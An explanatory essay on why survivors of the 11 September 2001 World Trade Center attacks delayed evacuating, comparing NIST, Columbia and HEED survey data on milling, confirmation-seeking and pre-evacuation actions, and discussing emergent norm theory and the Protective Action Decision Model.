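# Milling, confirmation-seeking and delayed evacuation in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001

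## The attacks, the buildings and the terms used

On the morning of 11 September 2001 hijackers flew two passenger jets into the twin towers of the World Trade Center in New York. Both towers burned and then collapsed. Most of the people inside got out, but most of those who got out did not leave the moment they noticed something was wrong. They looked out of windows, asked colleagues what had happened, telephoned home and collected their bags, and only then, typically after a few minutes, made for the stairs. Disaster researchers call much of this "milling". The fullest study of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that investigated the collapses, for which Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005), in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, drew on interviews with more than a thousand survivors. (Egress is the engineers'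 word for getting out of a building.)

American Airlines Flight 11, a Boeing 767, hit the north face of the North Tower at 8:46:30, across floors 93 to 99. United Airlines Flight 175, another 767, hit the South Tower at 9:02:59, across floors 78 to 84. The South Tower fell first, at 9:58:59, 56 minutes after it was hit. The North Tower fell at 10:28:22, 102 minutes after it was hit. People deciding whether to make another phone call before leaving did not know when the towers would fall, and neither did the firefighters on their way up.

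### The buildings

Each tower had 110 storeys above the concourse, the level of the underground shopping mall, on a square plan about 63 metres to a side. Lifts, stairs and pipes ran up through a rectangular central core. The floor around the core was open and had no columns, and many tenants filled it with desks in clusters of six or eight, sometimes 200 or more desks to a floor. Most office workers therefore had colleagues within earshot, and their view outside depended on which side of the core they sat.

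Three stairwells served the upper floors. Stairwells A and C were 44 inches wide and Stairwell B was 56 inches wide. The designers had worked from the draft of a new, more lenient city building code, and a one-page design note from February 1967 records the resulting reduction from six stairs in the older plans to three. At some floors, mainly those that held machinery, a flight ended and people had to walk along an enclosed corridor, in places more than 100 feet long, to reach the next one. About half of the people in the towers that morning had never used a stairwell in either building.

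Each tower had 99 lifts above ground, in three stacked zones. Express lifts carried people from the concourse to "sky lobbies" on floors 44 and 78, where they changed to local lifts. Someone who worked on the 91st floor took two lifts to get there. This system saved a lot of floor space, but it also meant that crowds gathered on two floors in each tower, which mattered when the second plane hit.

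The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which had run the towers since they opened, planned for phased evacuation. People on and near a burning floor would walk down to three floors below it, and everyone else would stay where they were. Its drills and scripted announcements assumed a fire of that size.

About 17,400 people were in the two towers when the first plane hit, with 8,900 (± 750) in the North Tower and 8,540 (± 920) in the South Tower. Averill and colleagues estimated these figures by projecting the number of survivors from a telephone survey and adding the number of dead. The margins are one standard error, so at 95 per cent confidence the total could be off by about 2,300 either way. A later chapter of the same study gives totals of 17,580 and 17,560, both well within that range. On an ordinary day some 40,000 people worked in the towers or visited them. At a quarter to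 nine many offices had not yet filled and the observation deck had not opened. It was also the first day of school for many children and the day of a primary election.

The two planes damaged the towers differently. In the North Tower, the crash destroyed all three stairwells and the lifts in the impact zone, with damage reaching down to floor 92. More than 1,300 people were above the 91st floor. Some lived until the collapse, but none escaped, so how quickly they reacted made no difference to their survival.

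In the South Tower, only Stairwell A stayed passable through the floors the plane struck. Stairwells A and C left the core at floor 76 and rejoined it at floor 82, so they were further apart on most of those floors, and Stairwell A was in the corner furthest from the damage. The stairwell was dark and smoky in places, and people had to crawl over or under collapsed walls. Averill and colleagues identified 18 people at or above the 78th floor at impact who got out. Twelve of them had been in the sky lobby on floor 78, where people were waiting for express lifts or deciding what to do.

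### Sixteen minutes, two problems

Between 8:46:30 and 9:02:59 the people in the two towers had different things to work out.

In the North Tower, 63 per cent of survivors knew something was wrong because they felt the building move, and the share was about the same near the top as near the bottom. What people saw next varied widely and depended only loosely on how high up they were. Burning fuel had poured down the lift shafts, so a survivor on a floor in the 40s saw flames push out around a closed lift door, while another in the 70s, much nearer the crash, found the ceilings, electricity and air conditioning all in order. The lifts had stopped. Lobby staff repeatedly tried to broadcast an order to leave, but the crash had disabled the loudspeakers. People could be sure that their own building had been hit, but most did not know what had hit it or which stairs were clear. One survivor's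 colleague said at once, "They did it again", meaning the terrorists who had bombed the Center's garage in 1993.

The South Tower had not yet been hit. Half of its survivors first became aware of the North Tower crash by hearing it, about a fifth by seeing something, 11 per cent by feeling something, and 13 per cent from somebody nearby. Even people who could see the fire directly through north- or west-facing windows sometimes misunderstood what had happened. One survivor took the paper glittering in the air for a promotional stunt. Another thought that a window-washer's rig had come off its track, then that the restaurant at the top of the North Tower had blown up, before noticing that there were several floors above the explosion.

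Perceived risk, meaning a person's sense at the time that they or others might be killed or hurt, differed between the towers. In the survey, 41 per cent of North Tower survivors recalled thinking at first that their own lives were in danger, and 48 per cent that other people's were. In the South Tower, 52 per cent recalled thinking that other people's lives were in danger, but only 29 per cent that their own were. That gap is roughly what one would expect of people watching an emergency in another building.

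People in the South Tower could choose whether to leave, and until their building was hit at 9:02:59 leaving was easy, because every floor still had three stairwells and a lift service. But debris was falling outside, and a survivor from a floor in the 70s recalled thinking it would be more dangerous to go out. Announcements at about 9:00 first told people to return to their offices and then, a minute before the second crash, said they could leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. Nearly nine in ten of the South Tower's survivors had nevertheless started to leave before their building was hit.

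Averill and colleagues advise considerable caution in comparing delays between the two towers, because people in each were responding to different evidence and had different ways out. The South Tower figures are also biased, because most people on its upper floors who waited too long died and could not be interviewed. The survivors from those floors therefore appear to have left sooner than the whole group did.

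### Four terms

*Evacuation delay* is the time between first noticing that something is wrong and starting to leave. *Analysis of Egress From the World Trade Center Towers* (Peacock, Averill and Kuligowski, 2013) describes the causes of delay as the reasons people did not start to leave immediately. The NIST survey measured delay up to the moment a person left their own floor. Averill and colleagues chose that point over the moment of decision because many people who had decided to leave did several other things first. One survivor, on a floor in the 90s just below the crash, tried to phone the company's head office, phoned home, checked that the server was still running, used a first-aid kit to stop a man's bleeding, and then set off for Stairwell C with a briefcase, a fire extinguisher and four diet sodas. Anything a person does between noticing the event and leaving is a *pre-evacuation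 action*. The word "delay" does not imply blame here, and it covers the time spent giving first aid as well as the time spent collecting the sodas.

An *environmental cue* is a sight, sound, smell or movement of the building that signals danger. For example, a survivor on a floor in the 20s of the North Tower saw that the hallway floor had twisted and that more and more burning material was coming past the window, and went to look for a stairwell.

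*Milling* means talking, looking around and moving about with others to work out what has happened and what to do. On a floor in the 50s of the North Tower, a chunk of ceiling fell and a woman screamed. One of the people there said they "stood and looked at each other". They tried to make sense of it until they heard a cable snap in the freight lift and the woman called to them to follow her voice to the stairs. Such groups tended to be small. The median North Tower survivor was with seven people when the plane hit, and about one in eleven was alone.

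*Confirmation-seeking* means checking a second source, such as a colleague, a phone call or the television, before acting on a first sign of danger. A survivor on a floor in the 30s rang home within four minutes of the crash to ask whether there was anything on the news. Nobody answered, so the survivor left a message and, having seen fire coming out of the windows above, went to the stairs with a co-worker.

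Milling and confirmation-seeking overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish them. A person can seek confirmation alone at a desk, and a group can mill about without checking anything. In their statistical model of delay, however, Averill and colleagues use "milling" for a single variable, whether a person sought additional information, which is closer to confirmation-seeking. They also count telephone calls among the pre-evacuation actions, so a call home to ask about the news could in principle be classed as either a telephone call or information-seeking. Anyone estimating how much time people lost by looking for information first has to decide which calls to include.

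### Where the word "milling" comes from

The term "milling" comes from the way restless cattle circle and jostle one another. American sociologists of the early twentieth century saw similar behaviour in restless people. In *Introduction to the Science of Sociology*, the standard textbook of the 1920s, Park and Burgess compared the spread of social unrest to the milling of a herd, with discontent passing back and forth between people. *Fundamentals of Social Psychology*, another early textbook, also compared human crowds to herds of cattle and shoals of fish, and held that feeling tends to overwhelm reason in crowds. Herbert Blumer, who according to *Collective Behavior and Social Movements* did most to shape the field along with Park and Burgess, treated milling as the elementary form of crowd behaviour. He argued that people who mill become more and more responsive to one another and less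 and less responsive to everything else.

Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, writing from the 1950s onwards, kept the term *milling* but used it to explain something different. They thought that people mill because the ordinary rules no longer fit and they need to define the situation together. Their talk produces an *emergent norm*, a shared rule of conduct that the group works out for itself. OpenStax's *Collective Behavior* illustrates the idea with the victims of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, who took supplies they needed to survive, which outsiders saw as looting. The textbook also describes a wider shift among theorists, from seeing crowds as irrational to seeing people in at least some crowds as behaving logically.

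*Individual and Collective Behaviors within Gatherings, Demonstrations, and Riots* (McPhail and Wohlstein, 1983) reviewed fifteen years of field observation. In the milling phase of a gathering, people walked about and talked in small clusters, which looked quite unlike the start of a stampede. It was extremely rare for a whole crowd to do one thing together, and when it happened it was soon over.

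From there the term passed into research on disasters and public warnings, partly through Dennis Mileti, a sociologist at the University of Colorado who was second author on the NIST study. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017), an experiment with emergency messages, treats milling as searching for and confirming information and takes its theory from Turner and Killian. An office worker ringing home to ask about the news is very different from a circling herd, but the disagreement over the towers still partly follows the difference between the term's two older meanings. If milling is inquiry, people who talked before leaving were trying to find something out from their colleagues, but if it is closer to what Blumer described, they were responding to their colleagues instead of to the evidence in front of them.

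### Three explanations and what is in dispute

Some researchers hold that people waited while they decided what to do, because the signs were ambiguous and checking with others was a sensible way to interpret them. Others attribute the waiting to disbelief and to other people's calm, which made it easy to treat a disaster as a nuisance and awkward to be the first to leave. Holding back because other people present are not acting is called social inhibition. A third view attributes the delay to instructions and procedures, including the announcements, the drills and a plan that expected most people to stay where they were. All three can be true of different people, or of one person at different minutes, so researchers disagree largely about how much each mattered. They also disagree about whether looking for information made people leave later, what the 1993 bombing and earlier alarms had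 taught them, and whether the delay caused deaths. Another question is how far any of this applies to AI warning signs, meaning public events or findings that suggest danger from AI but could also have a harmless explanation. AI has no clear equivalent of a stairwell, and few people agree on what leaving would mean.

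## How long people waited and what they did first

Most of what survivors reported about the waiting comes from three studies, one by NIST, one by public health researchers at Columbia University in New York, and one by three British universities. The studies could not question people who had died, and they asked survivors to recall, about two years later or more, how they had spent a few minutes of that morning.

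### Who answered the questions

Averill and colleagues had the best sample. Everyone who worked in the towers or visited regularly needed a security badge, and the Port Authority gave NIST its badge list, which had slightly over 50,000 names for each tower. The researchers drew 13,000 names per tower at random, leaving out North Tower badge-holders from the 92nd floor up because nobody there had survived. The list had no telephone numbers, and many of the people on it had changed jobs or had not been at work that morning. Interviewers had to find a number, get an answer, establish that the person had been in a tower, and persuade them to talk for about twenty minutes. They completed 803 interviews, 440 with people from the North Tower and 363 from the South.

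The response rate was 22.6 per cent. Interviewers established whether the person had been in a tower in 46 per cent of the cases they pursued, and 49 per cent of those who had been there gave a full interview. The low rate could bias the results if the people who waited longest were also the least willing to talk about it, and nobody knows whether they were. In the North Tower the rate also fell with height, from 25 per cent on the lowest floors to 13 per cent on floors 76 to 91. The researchers corrected for this by weighting, so that each interview from the upper floors represented about eight people and each one from the lower floors about four. But only 34 interviews came from people whose badges placed them on floors 76 to 91, so percentages for those floors are much less certain than those for a whole tower, which have a margin of error of about five points.

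NIST also held six focus groups and about 225 face-to-face interviews of around two hours each. The researchers chose people who had volunteered, had seen something unusual or had been recommended by others. The interviewer let each person tell the whole story without interruption, then went through it again with them, filling in a table with each action, its cue and the reason for it. Because people were chosen this way, the interviews are good evidence of the kinds of things people did but not of how common each was.

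Gershon, Magda and colleagues at Columbia analysed 1,444 questionnaires that survivors completed on paper or online (*The World Trade Center evacuation study*, 2011). The team started with a random sample from the same badge list, but then added people from the World Trade Center Health Registry and others who came through the study's website, which made it a convenience sample. The registry follows the health of people exposed to the attacks (Groeger, Stellman and colleagues, *Evacuating Damaged and Destroyed Buildings on 9/11*). It enrolled about 71,000 of them in 2003 and 2004, some from employers' lists and some who answered a media campaign.

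The British project, HEED (High-rise Evacuation Evaluation Database), recruited mainly through the same registry. Galea, Hulse and colleagues (2011) report in *The UK WTC 9/11 evacuation study* that 3,064 letters of invitation brought a 9.3 per cent response. The team interviewed 271 people, 129 from the North Tower and 125 from the South. Interviewers asked people to tell their story in their own words before asking more specific questions, and the transcripts run to almost 6,000 pages.

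People who join a health registry may not be typical of those who were in the buildings. In the Columbia sample 23 per cent reported a disability or medical condition, and 24 per cent of HEED's North Tower interviewees had a condition that might affect their fitness or mobility. Only 6 per cent of NIST's respondents reported a limitation that had made it harder to get out. Differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap, but Gershon and colleagues accept that response bias could too. Their sample also had many members of company fire safety teams (17 per cent), who tended to start leaving later than others, so the Columbia average delay may be slightly too high.

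### Three ways of timing the delay

NIST's interviewers asked people how many minutes passed before they left their own floor. On the Columbia questionnaire, people instead wrote down the clock times at which they first became aware of something unusual, concluded it was serious, decided to leave and began to leave. The questionnaire included a timeline of the morning to help them.

The HEED team's analysts estimated from each transcript when the person had set off, using fixed points such as the two crashes, rather than relying on people to supply a number. Their first time bands were too coarse to be useful, so the Greenwich members of the team went back to the North Tower transcripts and sorted 119 departures into ten narrower bands, which they then merged into three: under a minute, one to eight minutes, and over eight minutes.

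All of this evidence depends on memory, and there is one rough check on its reliability. NIST asked South Tower survivors both how long they had waited and whether they had started to leave before the second plane hit. Their answers put 86 per cent leaving in under sixteen minutes and 91 per cent leaving before the crash. The difference is within the margin of error, so people were at least fairly consistent. The Columbia team reports that nearly everyone in its preliminary interviews described the day as indelibly etched on their memory, but people may remember clearly what they saw and still misjudge how many minutes it took.

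The Columbia clock times suggest that people spent most of the delay deciding whether to leave. On average, North Tower respondents said they noticed something at 8:46, decided to leave at 8:51 and began to leave at 8:52. The South Tower averages were each one minute later. Yet 74 per cent of respondents said they did something else between deciding and setting off, such as gathering their things or looking for a colleague. An average of one minute is short for that, so some people may have given the time they got up to go as the time they decided.

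### How long people waited

The table gives the delays that NIST's telephone survey recorded, in minutes. The commonest answer of "1" means one minute or less.

| Where people were | A quarter had left by | Half had left by | Three-quarters had left by | Commonest answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Tower, basement to 42 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5.7 |
| North Tower, 43 to 76 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4.8 |
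| North Tower, 77 to 91 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 7.4 |
| South Tower, basement to 42 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6.3 |
| South Tower, 43 to 76 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.1 |

The table leaves out floors 77 to 110 of the South Tower. The mean there was 4.2 minutes, the lowest of any zone, but it is biased because it excludes people who waited and died.

Survivors from the lower floors of the North Tower most often reported waiting one minute or less before leaving. A quarter had left within one minute, half within three and three-quarters within five, but the mean was 5.7 minutes because some people waited much longer. For every 100 survivors, the mean implies 570 minutes of waiting in total, of which the quickest 75 people accounted for at most 225. The slowest quarter therefore waited at least 14 minutes each on average, and accounted for at least 60 per cent of the total.

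Both the NIST and the Columbia researchers put the average delay at about six minutes in each tower. Gershon and colleagues call this agreement remarkable, and it is some reassurance that the Columbia sample was not badly skewed. But the median, between three and five minutes depending on the zone, is a much better guide to what a typical survivor did. On most floors, someone still there after six minutes was among the last quarter to leave. The mean is also raised by a few very long delays. A few of NIST's respondents took more than half an hour, and the longest delay in the Columbia data was 44 minutes. If one person in a hundred waits 40 minutes instead of three, the mean rises by more than a third of a minute and the median does not change.

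Long delays also had different causes, which an average delay does not distinguish. Another HEED paper, *The UK 9/11 evacuation study* (McConnell, Boyce and colleagues, 2010), looked at how 126 people in the North Tower responded to the crash. Five of them did not start to leave until after the second plane had hit, more than sixteen minutes after the first. Three of the five were on the upper floors, where thick smoke or flames had blocked their way. The other two were lower down and seem not to have thought they were in personal danger.

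It is less clear whether people nearer the crash waited longer. NIST found that people on floors 77 to 91 of the North Tower left significantly later than those below, with no real difference between the lower and middle floors. It compared the logarithms of the times, which keeps a few very long waits from dominating the result. But in HEED, only 6 per cent of the 50 interviewees from floors 61 to 90 took longer than eight minutes, against 13 per cent on floors 31 to 60 and 8 per cent below that. The zones do not match, since HEED's top group includes many floors further from the crash, and both samples are small. Both studies found that people high up were less likely to leave at once. In HEED, 8 per cent of them left within a minute, against 16 or 17 per cent lower down. In the NIST survey, the first quarter of people on the upper floors took two minutes to leave, against one minute lower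 down.

HEED also found fewer very fast departures than NIST did. Of its North Tower interviewees, 13 per cent left in under a minute, 78 per cent took one to eight minutes and 9 per cent took longer. In the NIST survey, at least a quarter of people on the lower and middle floors had left within one minute, though some of those who said "one minute" over the telephone probably meant "more or less straight away". Galea and colleagues estimated that even the 11 HEED interviewees who did nothing before leaving took up to 1.8 minutes on average to get over the shock, decide to go and start towards the stairs.

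### What they did in the meantime

The three studies asked about activities in different ways, so the table below shows only the categories that can reasonably be compared. The figures are percentages of survivors, and a dash means the study published no matching figure.

| Activity before leaving | Averill and colleagues, North Tower | Averill and colleagues, South Tower | Gershon and colleagues, both towers | McConnell and colleagues, North Tower |
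|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70 | 75 | – | – |
| Gathered belongings | 46 | 57 | 40 | 51 |
| Helped others | 30 | 34 | – | – |
| Searched for others | 23 | 32 | 26 | 10 |
| Telephoned | 16 | 16 | 18 | – |
| Shut down a computer | 6 | 7 | 8 | – |
| Kept working | 3 | 6 | – | 3 |
| Waited for directions or information | – | – | 7 | 15 |

Talking was by far the most common activity, followed by collecting belongings. South Tower survivors were more likely than North Tower survivors to have done most of these things, as one might expect of people in an undamaged building. Very few people kept working. One who did, on a floor in the 60s of the North Tower, tried to fax some documents just before leaving and went back to the machine after finding that they had not gone through.

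Roughly half of survivors in each study collected their things, and differences in wording probably explain much of the range from 40 to 57 per cent. The Columbia figure covers only what people did after they had decided to leave. NIST counted everything between noticing the event and leaving the floor, so its figure would include someone who picked up a handbag while still undecided, and Columbia's might not. Columbia also separated "searching for others" from "seeking out friends or co-workers", which 33 per cent reported, and it is hard to say how many people would have made that distinction themselves.

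The low HEED figure for searching, 10 per cent, probably also reflects how the data were collected. NIST's interviewers asked directly about activities, and most of the Columbia questions were multiple choice, whereas the HEED analysts categorised what people had said in a long interview, mostly in their own words. Somebody who glanced into a few offices on the way out might well tick a box for searching but not mention it in an interview.

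Unlike the other two studies, HEED published the order in which people did things. McConnell and colleagues found that the most common first response to the crash was to look for information (25 per cent), followed by collecting belongings (18 per cent) and telling other people to leave (15 per cent). Only 10 per cent headed for the exit first. Another 29 per cent did so as their second action and 26 per cent as their third, so about two-thirds of people did no more than two other things before setting off. Galea and colleagues, who divided the actions into finer categories, counted an average of four per person.

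People's actions, and the order in which they took them, varied with their height in the building. On the lower floors, 18 per cent of people began by waiting for information or instructions, while nobody on the upper floors did. About 29 per cent of the upper group took protective action at some point, such as taking cover or sealing cracks against smoke, compared with about 9 per cent of everyone else. Only three interviewees called the emergency services, all of them on the upper floors. If people on the upper floors were slower to leave, it was partly because they had more to deal with.

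The survey percentages list activities separately, but one person could do several before leaving, and repeat some of them. One survivor from a floor in the 60s of the South Tower helped to look after an upset secretary, gathered her things in case the building stayed closed, went to the toilet, and returned to the north windows because of the commotion there. After an announcement she went back to her desk and rang her mother and her spouse to say that she was safe. Then two co-workers told her that people were jumping from the other tower, and she gathered her things again and prepared to leave. In the survey's categories, she had talked, helped, telephoned and collected belongings, and arguably sought information as well.

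### Who looked for information and who found it

When NIST asked separately about information, 28 per cent of North Tower survivors said they had looked for more before leaving, and 11 per cent said someone had given them some unasked. In the South Tower, 18 per cent had looked for it and 21 per cent had received it unasked. Most of those who looked wanted to know what had happened (81 per cent in the North Tower and 92 per cent in the South). Far fewer wanted an instruction to leave (17 per cent in both towers) or to stay (12 or 13 per cent).

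About 43 per cent of survivors who looked for information in the North Tower, and 39 per cent in the South Tower, could not find what they wanted. That is about one in eight of all survivors in the North Tower and one in fourteen in the South. At 8:48, less than two minutes after the crash, a man on the 78th floor of the North Tower rang the Port Authority police to ask whether his office should evacuate, and an officer told him to leave right away. A woman on a floor in the 100s of the South Tower heard a colleague shout to get out and ran to another colleague to ask what was going on. That colleague had no idea and kept walking. The woman followed anyway, partly in the hope of finding out, and ended up on the stairs.

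In the Columbia study, 42 per cent of respondents got information from face-to-face conversation, the most common source. Loudspeaker announcements, which reached only the South Tower, accounted for 12 per cent, landline telephones for 8, televisions and mobile phones for 7 each, and radios and pagers or other handheld devices for 4 each. Forty per cent of respondents said they had decided to leave because of what they learned from these sources.

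That 42 per cent is difficult to square with the NIST survey. Even if nobody in the NIST sample had both looked for information and received it unasked, the two groups together would make up only 39 per cent of survivors in either tower, by every route combined. The gap is wider still between the 28 per cent of North Tower survivors who looked for information and the 70 per cent who talked to others. Some of that talk certainly had another purpose, since people comforted one another and almost a third of HEED's North Tower interviewees told somebody else to leave. But a person who asked a colleague "What was that?" was seeking confirmation in the ordinary sense, and may not have thought of it, when surveyed two or three years later, as looking for additional information.

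Two teams coded largely the same North Tower interviews from the HEED transcripts, but they defined information-seeking differently and so reached different figures. The Ulster researchers, who worked with McConnell and colleagues, found that 31 per cent of people had sought information at some point before leaving. The Greenwich team under Galea and colleagues found that about 40 per cent had carried out two or more information-seeking tasks, and that others had carried out one. The Greenwich category was broader and included waiting for further news, which the Ulster team classed separately.

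So the share of people who checked with somebody or something before they left lies between NIST's figures of 28 per cent, which is almost certainly too low, and about 70 per cent, which is probably too high. The lower figure would mean that most people in the North Tower made up their minds from what they had felt and seen themselves, while the higher would mean that most worked out what to do with other people. NIST's statistical model of delay uses the lower figure.

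## The view that people checked with others in order to decide

Some disaster researchers think that most people in the towers worked out what to do together, and that this was sensible. Three of the best known are Dennis Mileti, the second author of the NIST study; Kathleen Tierney, a sociologist who has argued against the popular belief that people panic in disasters; and Erica Kuligowski, a fire protection engineer who worked on the NIST investigation. Mileti and Tierney both taught Kuligowski at the University of Colorado, and Tierney supervised her doctorate. Her thesis, *Terror Defeated* (Kuligowski 2011), uses 245 of the HEED interviews to trace what each person noticed that morning, how they interpreted it and what they did next. It is the most detailed version of this view and the source of most of the evidence below.

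### Why checking could be reasonable

People cannot respond sensibly to a jolt and a bang until they have some idea of the cause, because different causes call for different responses. If a workman has dropped something heavy on the floor above, there is nothing to do. For a small fire thirty floors away, the Port Authority's plan was for people to stay where they were. If it is a bomb, they should probably go. In the first minute, very few people knew what had happened.

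Asking colleagues was the quickest way to find out what was happening. Somebody at an inside desk could ask somebody at a window, and a newcomer could ask somebody who had been there during the 1993 bombing. The loudspeakers in the North Tower were not working, so waiting there would not have brought an official explanation. Some checks, such as standing up to look around or asking the next person a question, took only seconds. Others took much longer, especially in the South Tower, where people stood at the windows for several minutes.

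One North Tower survivor was in a windowless classroom on the 55th floor. She and her classmates spent about five minutes discussing what the noise might have been before somebody suggested that they get out. She later said that she probably would not have left otherwise, so the conversation delayed her evacuation but also prompted it.

Mileti had reached a similar view about public warnings by 1990. In a model he published that year with John Sorensen, people act on a warning only after they hear it, understand it, believe it and see that it applies to them. Checking with other people and sources helps with each step, so Mileti and Sorensen treated it as a normal part of responding to a warning.

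Even people who know a lot about fires look for confirmation before they act. Kuligowski describes the one fire she had been in, in her own apartment building. When the alarm went off in the night, she searched the apartment, checked the hallway and looked out of the window before waking her roommate. Nearly all the other residents stayed in their apartments with the alarm blaring. This is only an anecdote, but she looked for a second sign of fire even though she knew better than most people what smoke can do.

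According to this argument, checking was reasonable given what people knew at the time. It could still have delayed their evacuation, and NIST's path analysis, a statistical model of the steps leading to delay, is an attempt to measure that effect.

### Emergent norm theory

Turner and Killian's theory of milling explains why people would check with others before deciding what to do. People at work can usually rely on habit and convention to know how to behave. When something happens that these do not cover, which Turner and Killian called a normative crisis, people mill, asking one another what happened, what they should do and who should go first. Some of them, known in the theory as keynoters, propose an explanation or a plan, which the others take up or let drop. The milling continues until the group shares an account of the situation and a new rule for how to act in it.

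In the towers, the usual rule for an emergency was to wait for an announcement. On the 32nd floor of the South Tower, falling debris convinced a man who had worked there for over ten years that something serious was happening. He talked it over with other long-serving colleagues, many of whom remembered the 1993 bombing, and they concluded that "the smart thing to do, on our own, is leave". They had agreed on a new rule, which was to leave without waiting to be told.

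Critics objected that Turner and Killian described the new rules as if they came from nowhere. In 1973 Jack Weller and Enrico Quarantelli argued that people bring their existing norms and relationships with them, so an emergent norm is usually a revision of an old one. Clark McPhail added that a person's role and experience affect whether others listen to their suggestions. Turner and Killian accepted much of this in the 1987 edition of their book. The revised theory fits an office tower much better, because the people who called out "let's go" were often managers and floor wardens whose colleagues were used to taking instructions from them.

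Emergent norm theory describes how people arrive at a common course of action, but it does not predict which one they will choose or how long they will take. A group that talks can settle on staying as easily as on leaving, and both would count as emergent norms.

### Five questions

Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's decision model, first set out in full in 2004, is more specific. It draws on about fifty years of research into how people respond to disasters. Before the model's questions even arise, a person has to receive a cue, pay attention to it and understand it, for example by recognising that a smell of smoke is not burnt toast. The person then has to answer five questions:

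1. Is there a real threat?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which of those options is best?
5. Must I act now?

Anyone who is unsure of an answer looks for more information. This involves smaller questions about what they need to know, where they could find it, and whether they need it now. If the search fails, they keep looking as long as they think another source might help, then decide based on what they know. Not everyone goes through all five questions. Someone who is ordered to leave by a person they trust can skip most of them.

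Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, later regrouped the judgements that matter into people's perceptions of the threat, the available actions and the other parties involved. Kuligowski worked from the 2004 version of the model.

Much of the research behind the model concerned households that had hours or days of warning before a hurricane or flood, so it was unclear whether it would fit an office block already on fire. Kuligowski found that it mostly did, with some changes. People went back and forth between the first two questions, or answered both at once. They usually merged the third and fourth, because in a high tower they had few options beyond leaving, moving to another floor or sealing themselves in. Most took the first option that seemed good enough. If somebody suggested leaving, people often skipped the third and fourth questions.

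### From cue to stairwell in 245 interviews

Kuligowski started with 252 transcripts and set aside seven, mostly from people who had been on the ground floor or in the subway. That left 124 from the North Tower and 121 from the South. Whenever a person mentioned a new cue, she recorded in a spreadsheet what they had seen, heard or felt, how they interpreted it and what they did next. One person's record could take up 30 to 250 columns. She sorted the records by characteristics such as role or experience of the 1993 bombing, and looked for patterns. When a case did not fit a pattern, she either changed the model or, in a few instances, left the case out as an outlier.

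She classed each cue as more or less intense. Intense cues included the building swaying, smoke on the floor, the smell of jet fuel or a colleague screaming. Less intense cues included flickering lights, a muffled thud and colleagues carrying on as normal. She also classed the burning hole in the North Tower as less intense for people looking at it from the South Tower, because they often thought that the emergency was in the other building. That probably reflects how they felt, but it means that her rating already includes the person's interpretation of the cue. Her finding that intense cues led people to see an emergency is therefore partly true by definition.

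At first people gave eleven kinds of answer about what had happened, including an earthquake, a bomb, thunder, a construction accident, a lift failure, "uncertain" and "nothing". Experience affected which one came to mind. For example, a survivor on the 49th floor of the North Tower who had lived in Tokyo and California thought of an earthquake. As people looked around and talked, the answers narrowed to four: a large plane, a small plane, a bomb, or still uncertain.

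One survivor on the 82nd floor of the North Tower explained why the earthquake theory failed. The other buildings were not shaking and New Jersey was "just sitting there", so the cause had to be local. This is some of the best evidence in the dissertation that people were investigating what had happened. They did not always find the right answer, and few suspected an airliner unless they had seen it. People who thought of a bomb tended to see the danger, but some who settled on a small plane felt safe, because it seemed a minor thing to happen to such a big building.

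HEED's interviewers asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much at risk they had felt at up to four points that morning. Kuligowski used their explanations more than their scores, and distinguished between two levels of concern. People could think that something serious was happening in the building without feeling that they were in danger themselves. A survivor on the 52nd floor of the North Tower thought there had been an earthquake and knew that it "can't be good", but could not tell how much danger the people inside were in.

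Some people decided to protect themselves because they came to feel that they, or others they were responsible for, were in danger. This usually happened after several intense, consistent cues, at least one of which they had seen themselves. Everyone else acted when somebody told them to leave or when they saw others leaving. People followed an instruction only if it confirmed a fear they already had, gave them a new one, or came from someone they regarded as having authority or being knowledgeable.

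People who had crossed neither threshold went back to looking for information, or in a few cases to work, and the cycle began again with the next cue. Those who had crossed one began protective action, but not all of them went straight to the stairs. About half of the sample first helped others, mostly by telling them to leave. About two-thirds gathered their belongings or otherwise prepared to go, including 87 per cent of the women and 57 per cent of the men. Kuligowski suggests that the difference may be because men more often already had their valuables in their pockets. People spent none of this time deciding whether to leave, so the model's account of checking explains only part of the delay.

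### One survivor's path

A man on the 25th floor of the North Tower felt the building jolt and heard the explosion above him. These were intense cues, but he was not very worried. He thought of America as a place where "nothing ever happens", and he had worked on Wall Street for years without meeting any serious danger. He did not feel at risk, and so had not crossed the first threshold.

Most of one worker's department was leaving and urged him to come too. That seems enough to meet the second threshold, but his boss did not want anyone to go until they had the official story. In Kuligowski's terms, his colleagues had probably not frightened him, and the person with authority was telling him to wait. He stayed with a small group to wait for more information.

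Customers rang to say that there had been an explosion on the upper floors, or that a small plane had hit the building. Kuligowski classes a small plane as a non-emergency interpretation, so their calls did not change much. The group then smelled burning and went to look for the source instead of leaving. When they heard that a second plane had hit the other tower, one man in the group realised the situation was serious, because two crashes were hard to explain as an accident. He left more than sixteen minutes after the first crash.

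A man on the 60th floor felt the same jolt and heard a similar noise. He concluded at once that somebody had bombed the building again, as in 1993. He was a fire monitor, and within minutes he told his section to "just get out" and left the floor himself.

The model explains the difference between the two men by their memories, their jobs and the people around them. But if the man on the 25th floor had followed his colleagues out, Kuligowski could have said that he took their departure as a sign of danger. Since he stayed, she can say that they lacked authority. Because the model can fit either outcome, it is a good way of describing what happened but not a strict test of why it happened.

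### Early perceivers and the people who followed them

Kuligowski grouped people by when they first sensed risk. The table gives the percentages in each tower, which do not add up to 100 because some people did not say.

| When the person first sensed risk | North Tower | South Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Almost immediately after the first crash | 73 | 17 |
| Only after looking around and talking for some time | 13 | 55 |
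| Not at all before leaving | 7 | 23 |

Most people who felt their own building lurch sensed risk immediately, while most people in the building next door did not. Sensing risk did not stop people from checking. In the North Tower, 95 per cent of the sample looked for information at least once and 44 per cent at least twice. In the South Tower, the figures were 97 and 69 per cent. This study's figures for checking at least once are much higher than those in the other studies because a glance out of the window counted as looking for information. Its figure for repeated checking in the North Tower is close to the one Galea and colleagues found in largely the same interviews.

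A minority of people in each tower decided to act without waiting for instructions. Kuligowski calls these office workers early responders. They tended to be senior managers, floor wardens, former soldiers, or people who had been through an emergency before, most often the 1993 bombing. They either felt responsible for others or could easily imagine how things might go wrong.

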